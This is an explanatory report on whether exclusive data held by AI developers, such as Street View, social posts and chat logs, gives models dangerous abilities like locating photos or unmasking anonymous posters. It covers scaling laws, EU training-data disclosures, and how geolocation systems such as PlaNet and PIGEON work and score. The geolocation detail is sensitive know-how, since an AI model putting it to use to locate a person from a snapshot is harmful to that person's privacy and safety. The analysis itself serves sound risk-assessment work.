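# Dangerous AI capabilities that come from a developer's exclusive data

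## What does it mean for a dangerous capability to come from data rather than scale?

A few of the companies that build advanced AI systems also run search engines, mapping services, email, video sites and social networks. These businesses give them data that no competitor can buy, copy or collect in comparable form. Such exclusive data, also called proprietary data, includes street photographs, private messages, home videos and unpublished source code. A model trained on billions of street photographs might work out where a stranger took a snapshot, and a model trained on years of posts might name the person behind an anonymous account. Readers need some background on how developers build and test models to judge whether exclusive data gives models dangerous abilities that more computing power alone would not.

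### Training and scale

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, a developer runs it on a huge body of text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The model's loss is its average error on text held back for testing. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, is trained in a similar way, with images added to the data. In a second stage, developers grade the model's answers and adjust the weights to make highly graded answers more likely.

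Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as any one of these grew, provided the other two did not limit it. The curves are power laws, so each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by the same proportion, about 5%, and the pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore roughly forecast a planned model's loss before training it.

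Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a lower loss does not guarantee a gain in any given ability. In practice, though, scores on very different tests have risen together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories, the median was 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks in a public leaderboard from July 2026. This is why people commonly expect dangerous abilities to arrive with computing power, at about the same time for every developer that can afford it.

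This evidence is thinnest for image understanding, which is where the ability to locate and identify people would fall. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no image test, because too few models had scores on the only one available. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in scores that the main dimension doesn't explain and found a weaker, borderline pattern. It separates models that are good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, chiefly Anthropic's Claude models of the time, from models with the opposite profile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also fits one capability number to each model. The number predicts most scores well, but one model can still be better than another at coding and worse at image understanding.

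### What counts as dangerous, and how developers test for it

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research institute, calls an ability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Danger then depends on who is using the model. A police force with camera networks and phone records may gain little from a model that can work out where a photograph was taken, while a stalker who has only the photograph may gain the missing address.

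A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such a capability, and developers usually run one before release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes three common forms. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on one skill, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, that experts think an attacker would need help with to cause serious harm. A threat simulation has people attempt much of the harmful task, some with the model and some without.

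The measured effect of a model can depend on the test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using a model had no significant effect on whether they completed the work.

This practice relies on assumptions about scale. Some developers exempt models that used less than a set amount of computing power, and a relative assessment is informative only if dangerous skills improve along with general ones. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, a small model still gets a closer look if it has specialised abilities, for instance because its developer trained it mainly on biological sequences. So developers already treat data as a possible source of danger, at least in biology.

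### The claim as a counterfactual

To say that an ability comes from exclusive data is to make a claim about a model that usually does not exist. Take the actual model and imagine a twin with the same number of parameters and the same computing power, but without the exclusive data. If the ability falls sharply in the twin, it came from the data. If it hardly moves, the data was not the cause, however much of it the model saw. As a formula:

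effect of the data = score(N, C, with E) − score(N, C, without E)

Here N is the number of parameters, C the computing power and E the exclusive data. The twin should train on an equal quantity of ordinary data in place of E, because otherwise the result would combine the effect of losing E with the effect of training on less data.

The definition has a precedent for single documents in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The paper measures the difference in a model's average accuracy at predicting a document's tokens between training with the document and training without it. To estimate this, the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. A news report about a suspended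 Texas student scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than the other models did. Notices about stock options scored about 0.04 because the collection contained many near-copies, so models trained without one notice were still trained on others like it.

The point about the stock-option notices also applies to the larger claim. Data can be secret, vast and expensive and still add very little if a model can learn the same thing from other data. For example, a company's street photographs would have a small effect wherever tourists' pictures online show the same streets. An evaluator could also underestimate the effect of an archive by removing only one photograph, which changes almost nothing, so the comparison has to remove the whole archive.

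Nobody trains a leading model 400 times to measure the effect of one item of training data. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, shows that a single pair of models trained the same way, one with the item and one without, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that effect. Some researchers have removed dangerous subjects from training sets and measured the result. Outsiders who cannot retrain a model have to estimate statistically how it would have scored without the data.

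"Sharply" has no natural threshold, but the CSIS definition suggests a practical one, which is whether the ability falls below the level at which it would help a particular attacker. If a model can tell where 90% of photographs were taken and its twin can do so for 80%, the two are about equally useful to a stalker. If the figures are 40% and 2%, the danger comes from the data.

### Why it is a matter of degree

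Data and scale are not clean opposites, since scale includes the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two in one equation for the loss:

L = [(A/N)^a + B/D]^b

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. If D stays fixed while N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at a floor that depends on D. To avoid that floor, a model with eight times as many parameters needs about five times as much data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, uses "data-limited" for a model near the floor and "capacity-limited" for a model with too few parameters for its data.

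The equation counts tokens and ignores what they contain. Studies of factual recall come closer to the point. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. To the results from 16 of the models they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(a·log P + b·log S + c)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the training data covered it, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation in recall. Within limits, a developer can raise recall with either a larger model or more data on the subject. Size has the larger effect. In the middle of the range, ten times the parameters added about 22 points out of 100 within the Llama family, while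 ten times the coverage added about 8 points across families. But if the curve holds beyond the topics that Smith and colleagues tested, recall falls to zero as coverage does, whatever the size of the model.

A larger model also gets more from the same data. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), recall of simple facts rose from 13% to 53% as size increased from 160 million to 12 billion parameters across the Pythia models, which share one training corpus. In older comparisons, data mattered more than size. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that a GPT-Neo model had memorised 40% of the test strings and a GPT-2 model of equal size 6%. It attributes this 34-point gap to training data, while a tenfold increase in size added only 19 points. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better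 on facts than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, probably because its training corpus was seven times larger.

General progress in AI seems more able to replace exclusive data when an ability rests on skill than when it rests on stored facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training lets ever smaller models reason well, but that a model must still store any fact it cannot derive, such as the year in which a minor contest began. Li put obscure factual questions to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 100 of them, newer models did not recall measurably more than older ones of the same size. All the answers were public, so the study does not test exclusive data directly. If the same pattern holds for exclusive data, the skill of reading clues in a photograph should spread from developer to developer, but the ability to recognise one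 unremarkable back street should not.

### Three routes from data to ability

A model usually gains this kind of capability by training on the data. A model that trained on pictures of every shopfront in a city may recognise the bakery in the background of a birthday photo. The ability is stored in the weights, so it remains after the pictures are deleted, and anyone who copies the weights gets it too.

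Giving a model access to data at run time does not change its weights. For example, a user asks an assistant when the plumber is coming, and the assistant finds the answer in a confirmation in the user's mailbox. If the developer disconnects the mailbox, the assistant immediately loses this ability. This makes it easy to check whether the ability depends on the data, but a test of the model without its connections would not detect it.

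A developer can also use data to score or reward a model during training. Suppose a navigation company has a model estimate journey times and rewards the estimates that match drivers' recorded trips. The model never receives the trip records and learns from them only through the rewards. An ability gained this way is more likely to be a skill than a store of facts. It may be hard to trace to the data, since the model has no records to repeat.

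### Exclusive, purchasable and public data

Much valuable data gives a developer only a temporary lead. Some is scarce but for sale, such as news archives, commercial satellite images or test questions written by hired specialists. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries. The first buyer may get ahead, but a rival with a similar budget can buy similar data.

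Other data is public but laborious to gather, like scattered forum posts, local property records or the results of small competitions. Li gives the example of a student hacking contest at a Chinese university to illustrate how a lead in such data disappears. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o made up the names of the contest's challenges when asked about it. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. By April 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot could all name challenges from several years.

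A competitor cannot get the private messages on another company's service by spending more or waiting longer. Only exclusive data can therefore sustain a difference between developers, and only while no substitute exists. For example, a competitor with its own photographs of a city's streets may not need another developer's photographs of them.

### Two rival expectations

Exclusive data may give one developer's model dangerous capabilities that other models lack. In that case, the model would do much better on the tasks its data covers than its general ability predicts, rivals with equal computing power would stay behind, and an otherwise identical model trained without the data would fail at those tasks. Alternatively, general progress may soon give every leading model the same ability. The owner might get there some months early, but larger models, public data and better reasoning from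 clues would let the others catch up, and removing the exclusive data would weaken the owner's model only slightly.

Epoch AI similarly distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, from a "contingent" world, in which each ability needs its own data and work. It observes that benchmark scores look much the same in both, so the high correlations between tests do not show which world we are in. A contingent world would also not be enough for the first expectation, because well-funded developers would still converge if the data were for sale.

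Both expectations could hold for the same ability at different times. On the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, extra data helps most when recall is near 50% and less towards either end. Nobody has established that identifying places or people follows a similar curve. If it does, a data owner's lead would be widest when rivals perform moderately well and would shrink as everyone approached the top of the curve. A rival with no relevant data would stay at the bottom, even with a larger model. If general progress closes the gaps between developers, evaluators can use tests designed around one leading model for the others. Otherwise, they need to find out what data each developer owns before deciding what to test.

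## What exclusive data do AI developers hold, and what do they say about training on it?

Google stores Gmail users' messages but says it does not train its Gemini models on them. For the developers with the largest exclusive holdings, the table separates what data they hold, whether they have permission to train on it and whether they do. Outsiders can find out a fair amount about holdings and permissions, but only training on the data can give a model an ability that it keeps in its weights. Much of the table's last column comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish. "Apparently" marks an inference from the scores that outside assessors gave those summaries.

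| Developer | What it holds | What its terms or commitments allow | What it says it has trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Street View (more than 280 billion images from 110 countries), YouTube, Gmail, Search | Chats and uploads in the Gemini app, unless the user turns a setting off; Gmail only if the user shares it with Gemini | User data, with Gemini chats as the one example; data from its "business operations"; some YouTube videos |
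| Meta | Posts, photos, videos and messages on Facebook and Instagram | Adults' public posts and chats with Meta AI; no private WhatsApp conversations | Public posts and other data from Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft | Public and private code on GitHub; profiles, posts and messages on LinkedIn | LinkedIn profiles and public posts, unless the member opts out | Apparently user data in some models |
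| Amazon | Video from Ring home cameras, Alexa recordings, shopping records | Ring and Alexa recordings, on one outside reading of its privacy notice | "Proprietary data", which it does not name |
| SpaceXAI | Posts, images and videos on X; chats with its Grok model | Public posts, unless the user opts out; no public posts by EU users | X posts, images and videos; Grok chats; records from the coding tool Cursor |
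| ByteDance | Videos from Douyin and much of TikTok | Differs by app and country | Apparently user data in its language model but not in its video generator |
| OpenAI | Chats with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | Consumer chats, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT and Codex interactions |
| Anthropic | Chats with Claude | Consumer chats, unless the user opts out | Apparently user data |

### Google's archives

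Street View is the clearest case of an archive that a competitor would struggle to copy. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* reports that it holds 280 billion images, which Google took two decades to collect. In May 2026 Google connected the archive to Project Genie, an experimental system that generates environments for a user to move through. According to *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026), the user picks a place in the United States on a map, chooses a style such as "Stone Age" and describes a character. Genie then generates a world whose starting point matches Street View's images of that place.

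Genie receives the photographs at run time, when the user asks for a place. Rivas and colleagues do not say whether Google also trained Genie on the archive. The launch shows that Google's AI products can draw on Street View, but it is not evidence that a Gemini model has learned from it. It also does not show whether such training would help a model find places.

Google told CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos, but it did not say which ones or how many.

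Google denies training on its Gmail archive. After posts on X claimed that the company had started to train on people's mail, a spokesperson replied, "we do not use your Gmail content for training our Gemini AI model", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *The internet is saying AI is training off your Gmail account*. But in its help page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google warns people with personal accounts that it may train models on data they share from these services with the Gemini app. Someone who asks Gemini to summarise an email may therefore put the sender's words into a future training set without the sender having any say.

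Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google saves a user's chats, files, photos and shared screens when the Keep Activity setting is on, and may train generative models on them. By default it leaves out audio and the video from live conversations. If the user turns the setting off, Google stops training on future chats unless the user sends feedback. In that case, Google collects up to 24 hours of the conversation along with the feedback, including uploads and data from connected apps, and may keep them for three years. No setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

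Google can train its search AI on web pages even when their publishers have opted out of AI training. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified at a court hearing in Washington that the opt-out binds only DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, publishers had withdrawn 80 billion tokens from DeepMind, but the team that builds AI for web search could still train on the same pages. That is less than 1% of the text in the largest training sets, which exceed 10 trillion tokens. The text could still be exclusive to Google, because competitors can't collect a publisher's pages if the publisher blocks every crawler except Google's. The testimony was about web pages and is not evidence that Google trains on people's search histories.

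### Social networks

Meta and SpaceXAI train on public posts from their social networks. A competitor can read them one by one, but only each network's owner has the whole archive in one place and can process it without asking permission.

Meta started training on European users' public posts and comments on 27 May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and said it would leave out private WhatsApp conversations. According to the Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta announced that it would use all public information on adult users' profiles, including photos, videos and captions from any past year. Users can object, but an objection affects only future training, because nobody can yet remove the influence of data a model has already been trained on.

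Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model answers yes to both questions about user data and gives the source as "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". It also lists public posts from the same two networks under publicly available datasets, so a reader cannot tell whether the user data is more public posts or something less public. On its transparency site, Meta also lists people's interactions with its AI features.

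X has made a narrower promise. It agreed never to train Grok on EU users' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*. Swiss users can object to such training, as the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) noted in *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, lists X posts, images and videos among its training data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). It says it excludes users who have opted out, and it does not mention the promise about EU users.

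SpaceXAI updated that summary in August 2026 to cover Grok 4.6, which it had trained further on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a coding tool, so these are presumably records of how programmers work with it, which a web crawler could not collect.

### Chat logs, home cameras and code

OpenAI and Anthropic own no social network, and their largest exclusive holdings are users' conversations with their products. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. OpenAI ticked "No" for data from interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for data from its other products. SpaceXAI ticked "Yes" for both, but the only service it describes there is Grok. The two companies may have trained on similar kinds of data and interpreted the questions differently,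 so the ticks alone are a poor basis for comparing developers.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that in September 2025 Anthropic changed the default to training on chats unless the user opts out, and that it may still process flagged conversations after a user opts out. ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' terms, reads Anthropic's July 2026 policy as keeping this arrangement.

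Much less is documented about home cameras. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Privacy Notice* interprets the notice as letting Amazon store video and audio from Ring and Alexa devices and use them to improve AI systems. This is a third party's interpretation, and "AI systems" could mean the software that distinguishes a person from a passing car. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon lists only categories of training data for its Nova language models, namely licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives nearly the same list in a general disclosure for all its generative AI services. Neither disclosure confirms or rules out training on Ring footage.

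The best clue about Microsoft and ByteDance is a set of scores in *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The scores use "N/A" for parts of a summary that did not apply to the model. The user-data part is marked "N/A" for ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2. That part has ordinary scores for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and for Microsoft's MAI Code 1 Flash and MAI-Image-2.6, so both firms apparently reported user data for those models. The scores do not show whether any of it came from TikTok, GitHub or LinkedIn.

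### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission did not design it for people who test models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

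Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the form. The first of its three sections covers the provider, the model, and the types and amounts of training data. The second divides the sources into six groups:

- publicly available datasets
- private datasets from third parties, whether licensed or obtained in another way
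- data that the developer's crawlers collected online
- user data
- synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generated
- anything else

The third section is about copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. For user data, the developer answers one yes-or-no question about conversations with the model and another about its other products, then describes in its own words which services supplied the data.

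Developers give amounts only in bands, as follows.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

These bands are too wide to reveal even a huge exclusive archive. If a developer that had trained on 2 billion images from the public web added all 280 billion Street View images, its collection would be 141 times as large, but it would tick the same box. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found a similar problem with text. Six of the eleven models in Maynard's sample were in the top band, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. Developers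 may volunteer more detail, as Bria, which makes image generators, did when it wrote "479 million images" on its form.

The EU duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Models that were on the market before the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Most large developers used the delay to put off publishing. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary, while small open-source teams already had.

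### What Google says about Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a model card, a short document on a model's training, tests and limits. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the training dataset includes user data, meaning data from users of Google products and services, along with their interactions with the model. Google says it follows its terms of service, privacy policies and, "where appropriate", users' controls. The dataset also includes material that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", or gets from its workforce. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique by the European digital-policy group Open Future, quotes this passage and argues that developers should not be able to ignore the EU template at will.

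Google completed the template more than seven months after the release. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, covers a family of models that includes Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. According to Maynard, Google ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video, but answered only three of the form's six questions about kinds of source. It left the other three blank, which is different from answering "No".

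The written answers are nearly as general. Google describes its images as "photography, diagrams, and illustrations" and its video as including performances, clips and effects. It names no sites in the field for the most relevant domain names, and refers instead to public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors. It says that it trains AI models on data from users of its products, and gives chats with Gemini Apps as its one example. That statement covers Google's general practice, so it is less specific about this model than the model card, where Google states explicitly that the model's dataset includes user data.

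The form does not mention Street View or YouTube. Google repeats the phrase about its business operations, this time under "other sources", the heading for data that fits none of the other five groups. Photographs from Google's own Street View cars would belong there, since users did not upload them, no crawler collected them and nobody licensed them to Google. But internal documents or code written by employees would belong there too. YouTube videos could come under user data, crawled data or public datasets, depending on how Google classifies them.

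Street View's absence from the form is only weak evidence that Google did not use it. The form also omits YouTube, even though Google had already told CNBC that it trains models on YouTube videos.

Google gave the same answers on user data and business operations in its summary for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 is an open-weight family, so Google cannot take back whatever the models learned from users' data.

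### How well developers fill in the form

The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the *Quality Assessment* paper's three authors work, grades the summaries on 242 questions and groups the answers into scores for transparency and usefulness. Transparency depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness on whether its intended readers can find and understand it. Each part of the form gets both scores, out of 100. The part on crawled data has 46 questions, and the part on user data has only 14.

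In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find five summaries. By 7 August, days after enforcement began, the count had reached 39, and 20 models still lacked one (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The latest count, in the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries found and, preliminarily, 46 models without one. Fourteen of the 46 are Google models, including the video generator Veo 3.1, for which YouTube would be an obvious source. The Lab also notes that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, is investigating whether developers comply, and that those who don't risk fines.

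On user data alone, Grok 4.5 scored 100 for both transparency and usefulness, and Muse Spark scored 86 and 100. GPT-5.5 scored 74 and 50. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite each scored 45 and 50, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 33 and 0. These scores measure how well a developer completed the form and are a poor guide to how much exclusive data it used. Grok got its perfect score for a description that gives no amounts. A model trained on no user data can also score 100 for transparency, as the Swiss model Apertus did. Most of the highest overall grades went to small, open projects like Apertus, which have no large private archive to report.

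The Lab complained in August that most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated versions. None named the websites that its own crawlers had visited. Some published one form for a whole family of models, so nobody could tell which data went into which model. The Lab also complained that the summaries were hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

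### Other attempts to get answers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Google earned 5 of the 20 points for data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the points were for its crawler's opt-out rules, telling users about training, naming the models that generated its synthetic data, and explaining the purposes of synthetic data and of data processing. Google received nothing on the question closest to exclusive data, which asked for the five largest sources of training data from its own products. The Index's sample answer is one sentence that names a chatbot and a social network. A similar answer from Google would have shown whether YouTube was among its main sources.

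Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post high-level summaries of the data behind any generative AI system released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. xAI sued to overturn the law three days before it took effect. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI mainly argues that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in violation of the First. Simpson, writing for a privacy professionals' association, also reports a claim under the Fourteenth. Yet within eight months xAI had named X posts and Cursor records in its European summary, which suggests that it can identify at least some exclusive sources without giving up what it most wants to protect.

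### Why developers say little

Google cites security as its reason. It told the Stanford researchers that detailed reports on training data could help attackers poison a model by planting harmful material in its training set, or extract private information from the model. Poisoning is a real danger with web pages and uploaded videos, because an attacker who knows that a developer collects them can add more. The danger is much smaller with photographs from a company's own cars. Extraction is a risk with any private archive, since an attacker who knew that a model had trained on email would know what to try to extract. But neither risk is a strong reason to refuse to say whether Google trains on Street View pictures, which are already public on its maps.

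Competition is another motive for secrecy, which xAI makes explicit by appealing to trade secrets. If some of a model's quality comes from an unusual source, a developer that names the source shows rivals what to look for. This is a weak reason to hide truly exclusive data, which rivals could not obtain even if they knew about it. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that developers also want to avoid liability, because copyright holders and privacy regulators could begin looking for violations at a named source.

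### What an outsider can work out

According to these documents, SpaceXAI has trained on X posts, and Meta has trained on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test whether these companies' models can recognise people from what they write or post. For Google, the documents show only that it trained Gemini 3 Pro on some user data.

Readers cannot learn the amounts of data or the proportions of different sources from any of the forms. A developer that trained on a thousand Street View images and one that trained on all of them could truthfully submit identical forms. The template also has no field for the stage of training, so a reader cannot tell data that the model saw directly from data that only determined its rewards. Because the law covers training content, the form does not cover data that a model accesses at run time, and Google could connect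 Gemini to every Street View image without changing its summary.

Developers also fill in these forms themselves, and Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers. Outsiders can only learn whether a particular archive shaped a model by inferring it from the model's behaviour or by persuading the developer to tell evaluators in confidence.

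## How does a model work out where a photo was taken?

Geolocation means working out a photo's location from its content, without a GPS tag. A system can look for a similar photo whose location is recorded, learn what each part of the world looks like, or reason from road signs and plants. These methods need very different data, so an exclusive archive could help some more than others.

### Measuring a guess

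Researchers score a guess by its great-circle distance from the true spot, the shortest path between the two over the Earth's surface. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, calculate it with the haversine formula:

d = 2r · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ]

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Researchers summarise a system's guesses by recall at a distance, which is the share of test photos it places within that distance of the true location. The conventional distances are 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent).

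The online game GeoGuessr shows players a Street View scene and awards up to 5,000 points depending on how close they put a pin on a map. GeoGuess, the open-source version that 60 people played in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), has the same maximum. Players commonly approximate GeoGuessr's scale for a world map as follows:

points ≈ 5,000 × e^(−d/1,490)

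Suppose a photo comes from Lyon (45.76° N, 4.84° E) and a model guesses Paris (48.86° N, 2.35° E). The latitudes differ by 3.10° and the longitudes by 2.49°, so the sum under the root is 0.00073 + 0.66 × 0.70 × 0.00047, or about 0.00095. Its square root is 0.0308, which gives a distance of about 392 km and a score of about 3,840 points. The guess counts as a hit at the 750 km threshold but not at the 200 km one.

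A guess 25 km off would score about 4,920 points and a guess 1 km off about 4,997, so the game's points hardly distinguish finding the city from finding the street. That difference matters most to a stalker, so recall at 1 km (the share of photos placed within 1 km of the true location) is a better measure of the danger.

### Matching against stored photos

*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first modern attempt to geolocate photos from anywhere in the world. Hays and Efros collected more than six million GPS-tagged photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Their program reduces each photo to lists of numbers that summarise its colours, textures and layout. It does the same for a new photo, finds the stored photo with the closest numbers and returns that photo's location.

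The program placed 16% of its test photos within 200 km of where they were taken, up to 30 times better than chance, according to the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon (2008). It mistakenly matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi, and the Eiffel Tower at dusk to the Statue of Liberty at dusk. Hays told Carnegie Mellon that the method was better suited to recognising types of area than particular objects. For instance, a picture of Monument Valley brought up other scenes from the American Southwest.

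A matching program searches a large store of location-tagged photos each time it is given a new picture, so it needs the store permanently. It can only return places that are in the store.

### Dividing the Earth into cells

Google's PlaNet model picks a photo's location from a fixed set of map cells. To make the cells, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) divided the Earth into squares and kept splitting any square that contained more than 10,000 of their photos. They discarded squares with fewer than 50 photos, which left 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside. They then trained a neural network on 91 million geotagged photos from across the web to predict which cell each photo came from. For a new photo, the network gives every cell a probability. If the photo shows a fjord, the network might split the probability between Norway and New Zealand. The final guess is the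 centre of the most likely cell.

On the IM2GPS test photos, PlaNet placed 8.4% within 1 km, compared with 2.5% for an improved version of IM2GPS. PlaNet had 14 times as much data, so the new method doesn't account for all of the improvement. PlaNet's advantage was greatest on city scenes without a landmark, where its median error was 213 km, compared with 3,375 km for matching. On famous buildings, matching was slightly better, with a median error of 61 km compared with 75 km for PlaNet, because PlaNet can only answer with the centre of a cell.

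PlaNet needs its photos only during training, and the finished network takes up just 377 megabytes.

Weyand and colleagues also trained a version of their model on 23.5 million public albums from Google+, then Google's social network. A photo of a croissant could come from anywhere, but if the same album includes the Eiffel Tower, the photo was probably taken in Paris. Using the rest of the album raised the share of photos located to within 1 km from 14.9% to 32.0%. Google was training geolocation models on its own users' photos a decade ago, and people who posted many pictures were easier to locate than people who posted one.

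### Training a specialist on street imagery

PIGEON, a Stanford system that Haas and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, specialises in Street View images. They picked 100,000 random locations from GeoGuessr and downloaded four pictures of each, facing different directions. They took CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and trained it further on captions made from geographic data, which gave the region, the climate or the side of the road people drive on.

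Next they drew cells along administrative borders, since signs and road markings often change there. In PlaNet's training, a guess in the neighbouring cell counted as just as wrong as one on another continent. PIGEON's training gives partial credit for near misses:

credit = e^(−(dᵢ − d₀)/75)

Here d₀ is the distance in kilometres from the photo to the centre of its own cell, and dᵢ is the distance to the centre of another cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets a credit of 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets almost none. Finally, PIGEON compares the new scene with stored training photos from the five most likely cells and picks the best match.

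On 5,000 held-out Street View locations, PIGEON named the right country 92% of the time. It placed 40.4% within 25 km but only 5.4% within 1 km, and averaged 4,525 points. It also won all six of its games against a leading professional player. These results are for four views of each place. In an earlier version of the system, using four views instead of one cut the median error from 131 km to 61 km, so a single snapshot is harder to place.

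Comparing the photo with stored photos helped only at short distances. It raised recall from 1.3% to 4.8% at 1 km and from 35.0% to 39.9% at 25 km, but left recall at 200 km almost unchanged. The model could find the region from general features of the landscape and needed a stored photo from nearby only to find the street.

Haas and colleagues obtained their images through a game, so outsiders can get some Street View images. But 400,000 pictures are a tiny fraction of the 280 billion in Google's archive. The team also trained a related system for ordinary snapshots, PIGEOTTO, on 4.5 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia and no Street View images.

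### Reasoning from clues

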